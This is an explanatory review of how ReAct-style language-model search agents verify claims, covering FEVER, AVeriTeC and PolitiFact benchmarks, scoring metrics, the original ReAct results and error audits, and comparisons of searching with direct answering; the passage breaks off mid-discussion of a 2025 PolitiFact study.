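# Search agents for fact verification: how reliable ReAct-style language models are at checking claims

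## Checking a claim with a model that can search

Fact verification means deciding whether the available evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. A search agent is a language model that does this by writing its own search queries, reading the results and deciding when it has read enough to give a verdict. The agent may give a wrong verdict because it never found the right page or because it misread the page, and these two errors need different fixes.

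*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of test claims, includes the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the US county with the most people. An agent might start by noting that it needs two facts: where the riots happened, and which US county has the most people. It searches for "Rodney King riots" and gets the Wikipedia article on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which places them in Los Angeles County. It then searches for "Los Angeles County", finds an article that describes it as the country's most populous county, and stops with the verdict "supported". The full record of the agent's notes, queries and results is called its trajectory.

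The claim does not contain the words "Los Angeles", so the agent could write its second query only because it had read the answer to the first. This is the main argument for letting a model search more than once. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern behind current search agents, in which the model alternates between written thoughts, tool actions and the observations the tools return.

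Experiments usually compare the agent with simpler setups, ideally using the same model. The simplest is the prompt-only baseline, in which the model judges the claim without a search tool and relies on what it learned in training. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 this way in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, asking it to rate a statement's truthfulness from 0 to 100 without explanation. A model without search can probably answer questions about the Rodney King riots, but it can only judge whether a claim about a bill that a parliament passed last week sounds likely.

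Single-pass retrieval adds one search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a program uses the claim itself as the query, keeps at most eight passages and gives them to the judge, the model call that reads the claim and the evidence and returns the verdict. The program doesn't search again, whatever those passages contain. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages, which establish that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a French city. The passage about Alder shares only the country's name with the claim, so a single query may well miss it.

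A search agent can look for Alder once it has learned that Alder matters. In the same experiments, the agent can run up to six searches per claim before it passes the passages it chose to the same judge. In other systems, including the original ReAct, the agent gives the verdict itself. *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from older search-assisted models by who controls the search. The older systems searched once, or repeatedly by a fixed rule, whereas an agent plans its searches and changes the plan as results arrive.

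An experiment that compares an agent only with a prompt-only baseline can't separate two possible benefits, having evidence and choosing its own queries. Separating them requires a third arrangement, in which the model receives the results of a single search with the claim as the query. If that arrangement does as well as the agent, the improvement over the baseline came from the evidence, and the agent's additional searching didn't help.

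### What the search tool returns

An agent uses a web search engine through a search API, an interface that lets a program send a query and receive a ranked list of results as data. According to Google's *Use REST to Invoke the API*, each result includes a web address, a title and snippets of text that describe the page. Snippets can easily mislead because they are short and the engine picks them for their match with the query. For example, if the claim is that a senator voted against a bill, a snippet may show the words "voted against" while the next sentence on the page explains that the vote was on an amendment.

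To see that next sentence, the agent has to open the page with a separate tool. The tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* takes an address and returns the page's full text, including text extracted from PDFs, but it does not support websites that render their content dynamically with JavaScript. The search can therefore return pages that the agent cannot read. Opening pages also gives the model far more text to process, most of it irrelevant to the claim.

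Many experiments replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents, which makes results easier to repeat and lets the experimenters choose the search method. Keyword search ranks passages by the query words they contain. Its standard formula, BM25, gives rarer words more weight and corrects for document length. Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, uses a model to turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The model is trained to give texts with related meanings similar numbers, so it can match "physician" with "doctor", which keyword search cannot. Hybrid search merges the keyword and embedding rankings. A reranker then scores each of the best candidates (up to forty in most of Pavlíček and colleagues' set-ups) together with the claim and reorders them. It works only on a shortlist because running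 it over millions of passages would take too long.

### Where the test claims come from

To build FEVER, Thorne and colleagues had annotators write short claims from sentences in the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. The annotators then altered the claims, for instance by negating them, swapping one entity for another or making them more general. In a separate step, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also marked the Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted the claim, which serve as the reference evidence. The dataset has 185,445 claims, and about 17% of them need more than one sentence of evidence, as the claim about the riots does. The test set has the same number of claims for each label, so random guessing gets about a third of the labels right.

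The evidence marked in FEVER is incomplete. Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the claims to expert annotators, with no suggested time limit, and asked for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The ordinary annotators had marked only 72% of what the experts found, so a system can find good evidence that FEVER does not list.

FEVER 2.0 is a harder set of claims of the same kind. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which some teams built verification systems and others wrote claims meant to break them. These claims still used Wikipedia and the same three labels. One team rewrote dates, so that "in 2001" became "4 years before 2005". Another wrote claims that contained no name to search for. All eight systems scored lower on the attacks than on ordinary FEVER claims, and the strongest on the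 ordinary test fell from 68% to 36%. Those systems predate today's language models, so the scores indicate how difficult the claims are but are a poor guide to how a current agent would score.

The two sets share a weakness as tests of searching. Nearly every language model was trained on Wikipedia, so a model may be able to judge a claim made from a Wikipedia sentence without searching.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 real claims taken from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators first rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, since nobody can check "we have 21 million unemployed" without knowing the country and the date. They then broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered each one from web sources, using a search tool restricted to pages from before the claim. This restriction guards against fact-check leakage,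 where a system finds a published fact-check of the claim it is being tested on. Another annotator, who saw only the claim, questions and answers, gave a second verdict. If the two verdicts disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and the dataset excludes claims on which the verdicts still disagreed.

AVeriTeC labels each claim as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The last label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out something important. The labels are very uneven because journalists mostly pick claims that look false. In the test split, 62.0% of claims are refuted, 25.5% are supported, 6.3% are conflicting and 6.2% lack evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' system searched Google, but they later released a store of roughly 1,000 web articles for each claim, as *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes.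 Some published AVeriTeC results therefore use the live web and others use these fixed stores, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

Another family of test sets comes from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. It grades political statements as True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire (Adair, 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). The middle grades are for statements that contain some truth but omit facts or context, and Pants on Fire is for falsehoods that are also ridiculous. At least three editors decide each rating. Because the differences between neighbouring grades are small, researchers often reduce the scale to true and false. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024) counts Half True and above as true and the rest as false.

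Pelrine and colleagues collected 1,957 PolitiFact claims from October 2021 to November 2022 and called the set LIAR-New, after an older PolitiFact set named LIAR. They chose claims from after September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training data ended, to limit the chance that the model had already seen them. Newer models have usually been trained on much later text, which may include the fact-checks themselves, so the dates no longer give that protection. The set is also lopsided, with only 48 claims rated True and 1,663 in the lower half of the scale, so a program that always answered "false" would be right on 85% of them.

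Three annotators also marked whether each LIAR-New claim gives enough context to check it. They judged 927 claims possible to check, 581 hard and 449 impossible. Pelrine and colleagues illustrate the impossible group with a statement about what "the senator" said that doesn't identify the senator. Searching helps little with such a claim because it lacks the details needed for a useful query.

### "Not enough information" depends on where one looks

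A verdict of "not enough information" depends on the evidence used to check the claim. It does not mean that the claim is false, or even doubtful. In FEVER, that evidence is Wikipedia, and annotators used the label when nothing in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. Someone with access to a newspaper archive might settle the same claim quickly.

The label also depends on how much inference the annotation rules allow. One FEVER claim is "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia describes her as Colombian. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label the claim "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships and the Wikipedia sentence does not rule that out. Many readers would call it refuted. An agent that does so is marked wrong for using a looser standard of proof than the annotators, even if it found the right page and read it correctly.

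PolitiFact has no such label. Adair writes that speakers bear the burden of proof and should be able to produce evidence for their factual claims. An agent that finds no evidence for or against a claim has good reason to abstain, but on a PolitiFact test set an abstention can never match the journalists' rating. Experimenters must decide whether to count it as an error or leave the claim out, and the choice can change the score considerably.

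### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the verdict matches the reference label. Pavlíček and colleagues also count a run that stops without a verdict as an error, which is sensible for agents because they have more steps at which to fail.

Accuracy can overstate how well a system checks claims when most of the claims share one label. Pavlíček and colleagues drew 100 claims from AVeriTeC, of which 66 are refuted, 21 supported, 7 short of evidence and 6 conflicting. A program that ignored the claim and always answered "refuted" would be 66% accurate. Its balanced accuracy would be only 25%, because that measure averages recall, the share of each label's claims that the program gets right, over the four labels.

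Macro F1 also averages over labels but takes precision into account. Precision is the share of the program's verdicts with a given label that are correct. For each label, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The program's precision on refuted claims is 0.66 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.66 / 1.66, or about 0.80. It never uses the other labels, so its F1 for each of them is zero.

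| Reference label | Claims | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 66 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Supported | 21 | 0% | 0 |
| Not enough information | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| Conflicting evidence | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Average over the four labels | | 25% (balanced accuracy) | 0.20 (macro F1) |

On the same 100 claims, a real system had slightly lower plain accuracy than this program but much higher balanced accuracy. In 2026, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, using single-pass retrieval from small stores of annotated evidence, reached 65.0% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 25% for the program. *ClaimCheck* reports 53.2% accuracy for GPT-4o without any evidence on AVeriTeC's development split, where always answering "refuted" would score 61.0%. That figure alone does not show that GPT-4o knew nothing about the claims, because it may have spread its verdicts over all four labels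 and so got more of the refuted claims wrong.

The averaged measures also have a drawback, because a few claims can change them a lot. The sample has only six conflicting claims, so one more correct verdict among them raises balanced accuracy by about four points, compared with less than half a point for one more correct refutation. Small differences in balanced accuracy or macro F1 on a sample of this size therefore deserve little weight.

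Some stricter published scores credit a verdict only if the system also found the right evidence. The first FEVER system, from 2018, labelled 50.9% of claims correctly, but only 31.9% with correct evidence where the label required it. This rule is hard to apply on the open web, because many pages can establish the same fact. Schlichtkrull and colleagues measure how similar a system's questions and answers are in wording to the annotators', and recommend a cutoff of 0.25 for counting the evidence as found. When they had people annotate 100 claims a second time, the two sets of human answers had an average similarity of only 0.22. A system can therefore score low because it found different evidence or worded it differently, even if it had good grounds for its verdict.

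## The ReAct loop and its first test on fact verification

An agent that checks the claim about the Rodney King riots rereads its own notes and search results before it writes each new query. Yao and colleagues describe this as a loop. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as the text that a search returned, and takes an action aₜ. Everything it has seen and done so far makes up its context:

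cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible action in that context. In a search agent, the policy is the language model and the context is the text in its prompt.

An agent without thoughts picks its actions from a set A of commands that its tools accept. ReAct enlarges this set to  = A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. When the model picks an item âₜ from L, it writes a thought. No tool runs and no observation comes back, so a thought changes the context but not the world:

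cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought therefore adds no evidence about the claim. It can still improve the next action, because the thought is in the model's context when it generates that action. Once the agent has written that the riots took place in Los Angeles County and that it still needs the county's population rank, the next query is fairly obvious. A mistaken thought also stays in the context, and the model may build on it.

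Because L is unlimited, a model would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao's team avoided this problem by using Google's PaLM-540B, a 540-billion-parameter model that already wrote fluent text. They put a few worked examples in its prompt and left its parameters unchanged, a method called few-shot prompting. In the examples for questions and claims, a thought comes before almost every action. For longer tasks, such as games, the model could choose when to write a thought.

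### Three actions on Wikipedia

For fact verification, the model had three commands:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns the names of five similar ones.
- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, much like the "find" function in a browser.
- finish[answer] ends the run with a verdict.

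These tools were much weaker than the keyword and embedding searches available at the time, because the model usually needed a page's exact name to find it. Yao and colleagues chose them to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to make the model work out in words what to look for.

The FEVER prompt contained three claims, one for each label, which the team drew at random from the training set. They wrote the trajectories by hand and found that adding more examples didn't help. One of the three claims is that "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, in 2003. Its trajectory, in paraphrase, runs as follows:

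| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the song and check its chart position in 2003 | search[Beautiful] | No exact match, but five suggestions, including a Christina Aguilera song |
| 2 | The Aguilera song looks right | search[Beautiful (Christina Aguilera song)] | Aguilera recorded it for the album *Stripped* (2002) |
| 3 | This text does not mention Billboard | lookup[Billboard Hot 100] | First of three matches: the song peaked at number two in the United States |
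| 4 | The sentence gives the position but not the year | finish[NOT ENOUGH INFO] | |

The verdict matches FEVER's label, but the example may also teach the model to stop looking too soon. The lookup found three matching sentences, and the trajectory stops after the first, though either of the others might have given the year.

PaLM did something similar with the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, which FEVER labels as refuted. It searched for "Soyuz" and got a page that begins by explaining the word as a transliteration. It then searched for "American space program", found no mention of Soyuz, and answered "not enough information". Its last thought ended with "I am not sure if this claim is true or not", the same words that end the last thought in the "Beautiful" example. A search for the Soyuz spacecraft would probably have settled the claim.

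When the same model reasoned without searching, it wrote that Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft, which was enough to reach the right verdict. But it then noted that NASA and Russia had worked together on the International Space Station and wrongly gave the verdict "supported".

Searching worked better on the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The agent found that the film dates from 2007 and refuted the claim, whereas the model without search agreed that the date was 2010. Many FEVER claims depend on one small detail like this, and Yao and colleagues give this as one reason searching helps on this dataset.

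### The 2022 results

The team tested which part of the loop helped by deleting parts of the same hand-written examples to make simpler prompts. Standard prompting keeps only the claim and the verdict. Chain of thought also keeps the reasoning, so the model reasons before giving its verdict but never searches. A third prompt keeps the searches and their results but removes the reasoning.

They also tested self-consistency, which takes the most common verdict from several chains of thought. They used 21 chains per claim, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. If the model has learned a fact well, most chains should use it and agree, but they are more likely to differ if the model is inventing the fact.

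The team ran the same comparison on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer. All the scores below, except those in the last row, are for PaLM-540B in 2022.

| Method | FEVER accuracy (%) | HotpotQA exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 57.1 | 28.7 |
| Chain of thought | 56.3 | 29.4 |
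| Vote over 21 chains | 60.4 | 33.4 |
| Acting without thoughts | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| ReAct | 60.9 | 27.4 |
| Vote, then ReAct if the chains disagree | 64.6 | 34.2 |
| ReAct, then vote if ReAct does not finish | 62.0 | 35.1 |
| Best supervised system cited | 89.5 | 67.5 |

On FEVER, ReAct scored 4.6 points above a single chain of thought but only half a point above the vote. Half a point is too little to rank the two methods, since a score near 60% on 500 claims has a standard error of about 2.2 points. ReAct's reported score with PaLM also varies by 1.3 points, from 60.9% in the paper to 62.2% on the team's code page, *ReAct Prompting*, which used 500 random claims. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-3 reached only 54% with the same method.

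The vote also had the advantage of 21 attempts at each claim, while ReAct had one. A vote over several ReAct runs would have been a closer comparison.

On HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than chain of thought and slightly worse than standard prompting. This is surprising because the questions are designed to need several passages, yet access to Wikipedia did not guarantee a better answer. The weak search commands and the errors described below may partly explain the result.

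The supervised systems, trained on many labelled examples, scored far higher, but the FEVER figure of 89.5% exaggerates the gap. It matches a result in Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, for a version of FEVER with only two labels, supported and refuted, whereas ReAct had to choose among three. On the three-label version, Lewis and colleagues' system scored 72.5%, and the best system they cite scored 76.8%. ReAct was therefore about 12 to 16 points behind, rather than 29. Even this comparison is rough, since the systems may not have been tested on the same claims.

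Lewis's team also trained BART, a model with about 400 million parameters, to label FEVER claims without retrieving anything. It reached 64.0%, about three points more than ReAct scored with a model over a thousand times larger and access to Wikipedia. Training on FEVER probably taught BART how the annotators phrase and label claims, including when they use "not enough information". Three examples in a prompt can't convey much of that, so a low score on FEVER can reflect unfamiliarity with the labelling rules as well as poor searching.

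All of these FEVER figures count only verdicts, so ReAct's 60.9% may include claims on which the agent found nothing useful and guessed correctly. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) explains that the FEVER competition ranked systems by a stricter score that also counts evidence.

### Combining search with a vote

Yao and colleagues noticed that ReAct stayed closer to the facts, while chain of thought was better at structuring an argument. They wrote two simple rules for switching between them.

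Under one rule, the model starts with ReAct and falls back on the vote if it has not answered within five steps on FEVER or seven on HotpotQA. The team found that allowing more steps didn't help. Only 1.33% of the FEVER runs that ended with a correct answer took all five steps.

This rule raised ReAct's FEVER score by only 1.1 points, to 62.0%. It can help when a run never finishes, but it would not have changed the wrong verdict in the Soyuz run, which finished after three steps. On HotpotQA, the same rule added 7.7 points and gave the best result of any prompting method.

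The other rule starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets less than half the votes. It produced the best FEVER score, 64.6%, which is 4.2 points above the vote alone. This is probably because the chains tend to disagree on claims where the model's memory is unreliable. The vote is little better than a guess on those claims, so searching can help a lot. When the chains agree, the model keeps its answer and avoids the risk of being misled by a poor search.

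This rule sends fewer claims to search than one might expect, because with three labels the model searches only if all three receive votes and none reaches half, as with a split of 9, 7 and 5. If the chains split between only two labels, one must have at least half the votes, so the model never searches. Eleven votes for "supported" and ten for "refuted" would count as agreement, although the answer is plainly uncertain.

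All of the improvement over the vote must come from the claims that the rule sends to search. If those were a fifth of the total, ReAct would have to be about 21 points more accurate than the vote on them, far more than the half-point difference between the two methods across all claims. The experiment therefore supports searching selectively more than it supports searching every time.

Combining the methods also made the vote cheaper. Both combinations matched the score of the 21-chain vote with only three to five chains.

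### What went wrong in the failed runs

The team then read a sample of 200 trajectories by hand. For each of ReAct and chain of thought, they took 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones. The sample comes from HotpotQA, not FEVER, but the results are relevant to fact verification because the agent used the same Wikipedia commands on both.

| Cause of the wrong answer on HotpotQA | ReAct | Chain of thought |
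|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | does not apply |
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer that did not match the reference wording | 29% | 28% |

Without search, most of the model's errors were invented facts, such as giving 1916 as the first year of a scientific journal when the reference answer was 1909. Once the model could search, most errors came from poor use of the search tool or of what it had found. In one common failure, the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that it couldn't break out of this loop because it always chose the most probable next word.

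The label "reasoning error" covers more than misreading evidence. One example is a question about an actress who appeared in the musical *Hairspray* alongside nine named people. The agent started looking up those people one by one, though searching for the musical would have been a more direct way to find the cast. This is a mistake in planning the search, and better judgment of evidence would not fix it. The 47% and 23% in the table therefore do not measure how often the agent misread evidence and how often it failed to find any. Later error audits separate the two more carefully.

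Despite the zero for hallucination, 6% of ReAct's correct answers rested on hallucinated reasoning or facts, compared with 14% for chain of thought. In one of these cases, the question was which board game came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The agent found a district of Venice called San Marco and a 2013 film called *About Time*, concluded that San Marco came first, and was marked correct. A fact-checking test would count a run like this as a correct verdict even though its evidence was about different things.

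The percentages are also imprecise because each group has only 50 trajectories. The 95% margin of error on the 47% is about 14 points either way. The difference in hallucination between the two methods is too large for sampling error to explain, but the ranking of the smaller categories is less certain.

ReAct's mix of errors on FEVER would probably differ from its mix on HotpotQA. Answers that fail on wording make up 29% of its HotpotQA errors, and these can't occur on FEVER, where it picks one of three fixed labels. Without them, about two-thirds of the remaining errors would be reasoning errors and one-third would be useless searches. FEVER has its own disputes over labels, though, such as the one for the claim that Shakira is Canadian.

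Searching a live source can also turn up answers newer than those in the test. In an example from Yao and colleagues, ReAct found the current size of a hotel, but the dataset still had the old figure. An agent that reads today's Wikipedia can be marked wrong on FEVER in the same way, because the annotators used an older copy.

### Fine-tuning on successful runs

On HotpotQA, few-shot ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods with the smaller versions of PaLM, which have 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. These models seem to have had trouble learning both the reasoning and the use of the commands from a handful of examples.

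The team then fine-tuned the two smaller models, training them further on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in correct answers. The models learned to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations in each trajectory. The team did the same for the other methods, and after fine-tuning ReAct went from the worst method to the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model.

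Fine-tuning helped much less when the examples contained no searches. Those models got worse soon after training began, while the models that learned to search kept improving for longer. Yao and colleagues argue that examples without searches mostly teach a model to memorise facts, which don't help with the next question, while search trajectories teach it how to find facts. This explanation is plausible, but the result covers only HotpotQA, and the gains on FEVER may differ in size.

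Selecting trajectories by their final answer also lets through some that contain hallucinations. If the rate was 6%, as among the correct runs in the hand-labelled sample, about 180 of the 3,000 training examples contained them. Later agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many runs and is rewarded for good ones, have a similar problem when the reward depends only on the verdict.

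### Whether the written thoughts help

The idea that thoughts improve actions has drawn criticism. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested it by changing the examples in the prompt. They used AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores in a simulated house, such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. An expanded version of the paper, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop, a simulated online store. Neither version used FEVER or HotpotQA.

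One change gathered all the thoughts in each example into a single plan at the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo then completed 46.6% of the AlfWorld tasks, up from 27.6% with ordinary ReAct. Another change replaced the thoughts with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step, and the same model still completed 30%. But Claude 3 Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the empty phrase, so the content of the thoughts apparently mattered for that model.

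The comparison with acting alone was just as uneven. A 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 70.0% of the tasks without thoughts and 26.7% with them. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better without thoughts, but Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Instruct did better with them. These results undermine the claim that thoughts help in general, but they do not show that thoughts are useless.

All the models depended heavily on examples that resembled the task. When both examples came from a different kind of chore, every model Bhambri and colleagues report on in this test fell below 7%, although the chores share most of their actions. The researchers conclude that the models largely copied the examples and did little reasoning. In the Soyuz run, PaLM took its closing words from the prompt, which suggests that it did some copying on FEVER too.

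The results apply only partly to fact verification. A plan written in advance works well in AlfWorld because the agent can decide at the start to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere. The second query about the riots could not have been part of such a plan. But the original evidence that thoughts help on FEVER was not strong. ReAct beat acting without thoughts by only two points on FEVER, compared with 26 points between the best runs of each on AlfWorld. The critics failed to reproduce the AlfWorld advantage with several newer models.

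### From written commands to built-in tool calling

In the original set-up, the model produces only text. A separate program looks for a line such as search[Beautiful], runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The program must also stop the model after each command, or the model may invent the result. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in 2023 that the developer's job is to implement extra actions, teach the model to request them and feed back the results. The code page for *ReAct Prompting* points people with other tasks to LangChain, a software library with a ready-made ReAct agent that needs no worked examples.

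Programs can easily fail to read commands written as plain text. GPT-4o scored zero on AlfWorld in every version of the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues because it kept explaining why earlier actions had failed and put justifications before its commands, which the program then couldn't read. The researchers did not loosen the program's formatting rules for one model. This kept the comparison consistent, but it means the zero is weak evidence about whether GPT-4o could plan the chores.

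Built-in tool calling removes most of this problem. The developer describes each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model is trained to request tools in a fixed format, separate from any text meant for the reader, and each result comes back marked as the output of that tool. Some companies also run the tools themselves, so a developer can switch on web search without writing the loop.

Training has also replaced much of the guidance that models in 2022 got from the example thoughts in a few hand-written trajectories. Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought before they answer, often through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and many can reason again after each search result. A current search agent may therefore start with only an instruction and a list of tools, though it still follows the loop of context, action and observation.

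For this reason, PaLM's 60.9% is a poor guide to the accuracy of a current agent, and the sensitivity to examples that the critics found may not apply when the prompt has none. Even with better formatting, an agent can still send a valid request for the wrong page or stop too early, as PaLM did with Soyuz. These mistakes can be harder to trace than they were in 2022, because some companies show the queries and results but only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it.

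## Searching compared with asking the model directly

On FEVER in 2022, ReAct scored 4.6 points above the same model reasoning without a search tool. With later models, the difference ranges from a loss of 36 points to a gain of 50, but these comparisons used different agents and tests. Some agents could find a published fact-check of the claim, while others could read only Wikipedia, and the experimenters counted abstentions differently.

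A difference in accuracy also shows only the net effect of searching, which corrects some verdicts the model would have got wrong and spoils some it would have got right. If searching corrects 12% of the verdicts and spoils 9%, accuracy rises by only 3 points, although searching affected about a fifth of the verdicts. It therefore helps to know which verdicts were corrected and which were spoiled.

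### PolitiFact claims and Google in 2023

Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without Google search. They drew 500 claims for each of PolitiFact's six grades, 3,000 in all, from fact-checks published between 2007 and 2022. In both conditions the model received the claim, who made it and when. It could answer with one of the six grades or with "uncertain".

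In the search condition, the model worked as a ReAct agent. It wrote a Google query, received ten results and either answered or searched again, up to three times. If it still had no verdict, it had to give one from what it had found. Quelle and Bovet removed PolitiFact's own pages from the results so that the agent could not copy the grade, but fact-checks from other outlets could still appear. In one published example, the results include a CNN article that fact-checks Donald Trump's tweets on the subject of the claim.

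The agent read only titles, addresses and snippets. Quelle and Bovet tried giving it full pages, but the text was too much for the models, which could take in about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Using BM25 to select the most relevant passages of each page did not improve the results either. A current agent that opens pages and can take in far more text might do better on the same claims.

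The main results group PolitiFact's six grades into two, treating the lower three as false and the upper three as true. A verdict counts as correct if it falls in the same group as PolitiFact's. The averages below give each of the six grades equal weight.

| PolitiFact grade | GPT-3.5, no search (%) | GPT-3.5, search (%) | GPT-4, no search (%) | GPT-4, search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 92.2 | 93.4 | 91.8 | 93.9 |
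| False | 81.6 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| Mostly False | 79.6 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 55.8 |
| Half True | 36.2 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 67.3 |
| Mostly True | 42.4 | 67.3 | 79.3 | 80.9 |
| True | 49.1 | 67.6 | 71.3 | 84.9 |
| Average of the false grades | 84.5 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 78.6 |
| Average of the true grades | 42.5 | 62.2 | 67.5 | 77.7 |
| Average of all six | 63.5 | 73.3 | 75.2 | 78.2 |

Searching added almost 10 points for GPT-3.5 and only 3 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's whole gain came from true claims, which it accepted more often when it had evidence. Its average on false claims did not change. Without search, it tended to call claims false, so it scored well on false claims and poorly on true ones.

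With search, GPT-4 gained 10.2 points on true claims and lost 4.2 on false ones. The largest gain was on Half True claims and most of the loss was on Mostly False claims, the two grades on either side of the line between true and false. GPT-4's average score over those two grades rose only from 60.3% to 61.5%, so searching mostly made it more inclined to put a mixed claim on the true side and did little to help it tell the two grades apart. The improvement on claims rated fully True, from 71.3% to 84.9%, is better evidence that the search results were useful.

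Neither model could reproduce the exact grade reliably. With search, GPT-3.5's average on the six-way scale rose from 24.7% to 27.9%, while GPT-4's fell from 36.7% to 34.4%. Random guessing would get about 17%.

Quelle and Bovet also never explain how they counted "uncertain" answers, so it is somewhat unclear what these percentages measure. With 500 claims in each grade, every score should be a multiple of 0.2%, but the table contains figures such as 92.19%. They must therefore have left some claims out, most likely those the model called "uncertain".

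Another figure supports this. Without search, GPT-4 called 22.89% of claims false. Half of the 3,000 claims were on the false side, and GPT-4 supposedly got 83% of those right, which would require a false verdict on at least 41% of all claims. The two figures are compatible if GPT-4 often abstained and the table ignores those claims, or if 22.89% counts only the grade "False". The paper is unclear about the second possibility.

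If the table ignores abstentions, the scores with and without search cover different sets of claims. An agent that found enough evidence to answer some hard claims would get no credit for answering them and might lower its average. The true benefit of search for GPT-4 could therefore be larger or smaller than the 3-point gain.

Two of the published failures show how an agent can find relevant pages and still disagree with PolitiFact. In one, Donald Trump claimed that the Obama administration gave Iran "$400 million in ransom payment cash". The agent found several reports of the payment and of the dispute over its purpose, and answered "half true". PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False. The two verdicts are adjacent on the six-way scale, but the agent's answer counts as an error because they fall on opposite sides of the line between true and false.

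The other claim was Paul Ryan's statement in September 2014 that Miller Brewing and Anheuser-Busch were no longer US companies. PolitiFact rated it True because both had parent companies based overseas. The agent searched for Miller's "current ownership and headquarters". The results described Miller as an American brewery in Milwaukee, but they also mentioned its joint venture with SABMiller and later changes of owner. The agent concluded that both were still US companies, "although their ownership has changed", and answered "false".

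The agent found the subject of the claim but took "US company" to mean a company that operates in the United States, while Ryan was talking about who owned it. It also asked about current ownership, although the claim dated from 2014, and the published record shows no query about Anheuser-Busch. A better search engine would not have fixed the misreading of "US company".

Quelle and Bovet expected that models without search might do worse on claims made after September 2021, when their main training data ended, but saw no sudden drop. They suggest that later training on human feedback may have added newer knowledge. The later claims may also have been easier to judge from their wording. Either way, a claim's date does not reliably show whether the model needed to search.

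A second experiment tested GPT-3.5 on claims in 14 languages. On the English claims, search raised accuracy from 61.0% to 80.2%, but the F1 score rose only from 68.7% to 71.3%. On English translations of the claims in the other 13 languages, search raised accuracy for 12 languages but F1 for only seven. The numbers of true and false claims varied by language, so the large gains in accuracy probably overstate how much better the model became at telling true claims from false ones.

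### When the search can find the original fact-check

The largest reported gain from search comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. The models chose one of PolitiFact's six grades or answered "not enough information", and the main score was macro F1 over the six grades. Four set-ups used the search tools that OpenAI and Google supply with their models.

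Without search, the standard models did very badly. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's grade on 27% of the claims. A program that always answered "False" would have matched 31%, though its macro F1 would have been only 0.08. Reasoning models did little better. OpenAI's o1 had the highest macro F1 without search, at 0.38.

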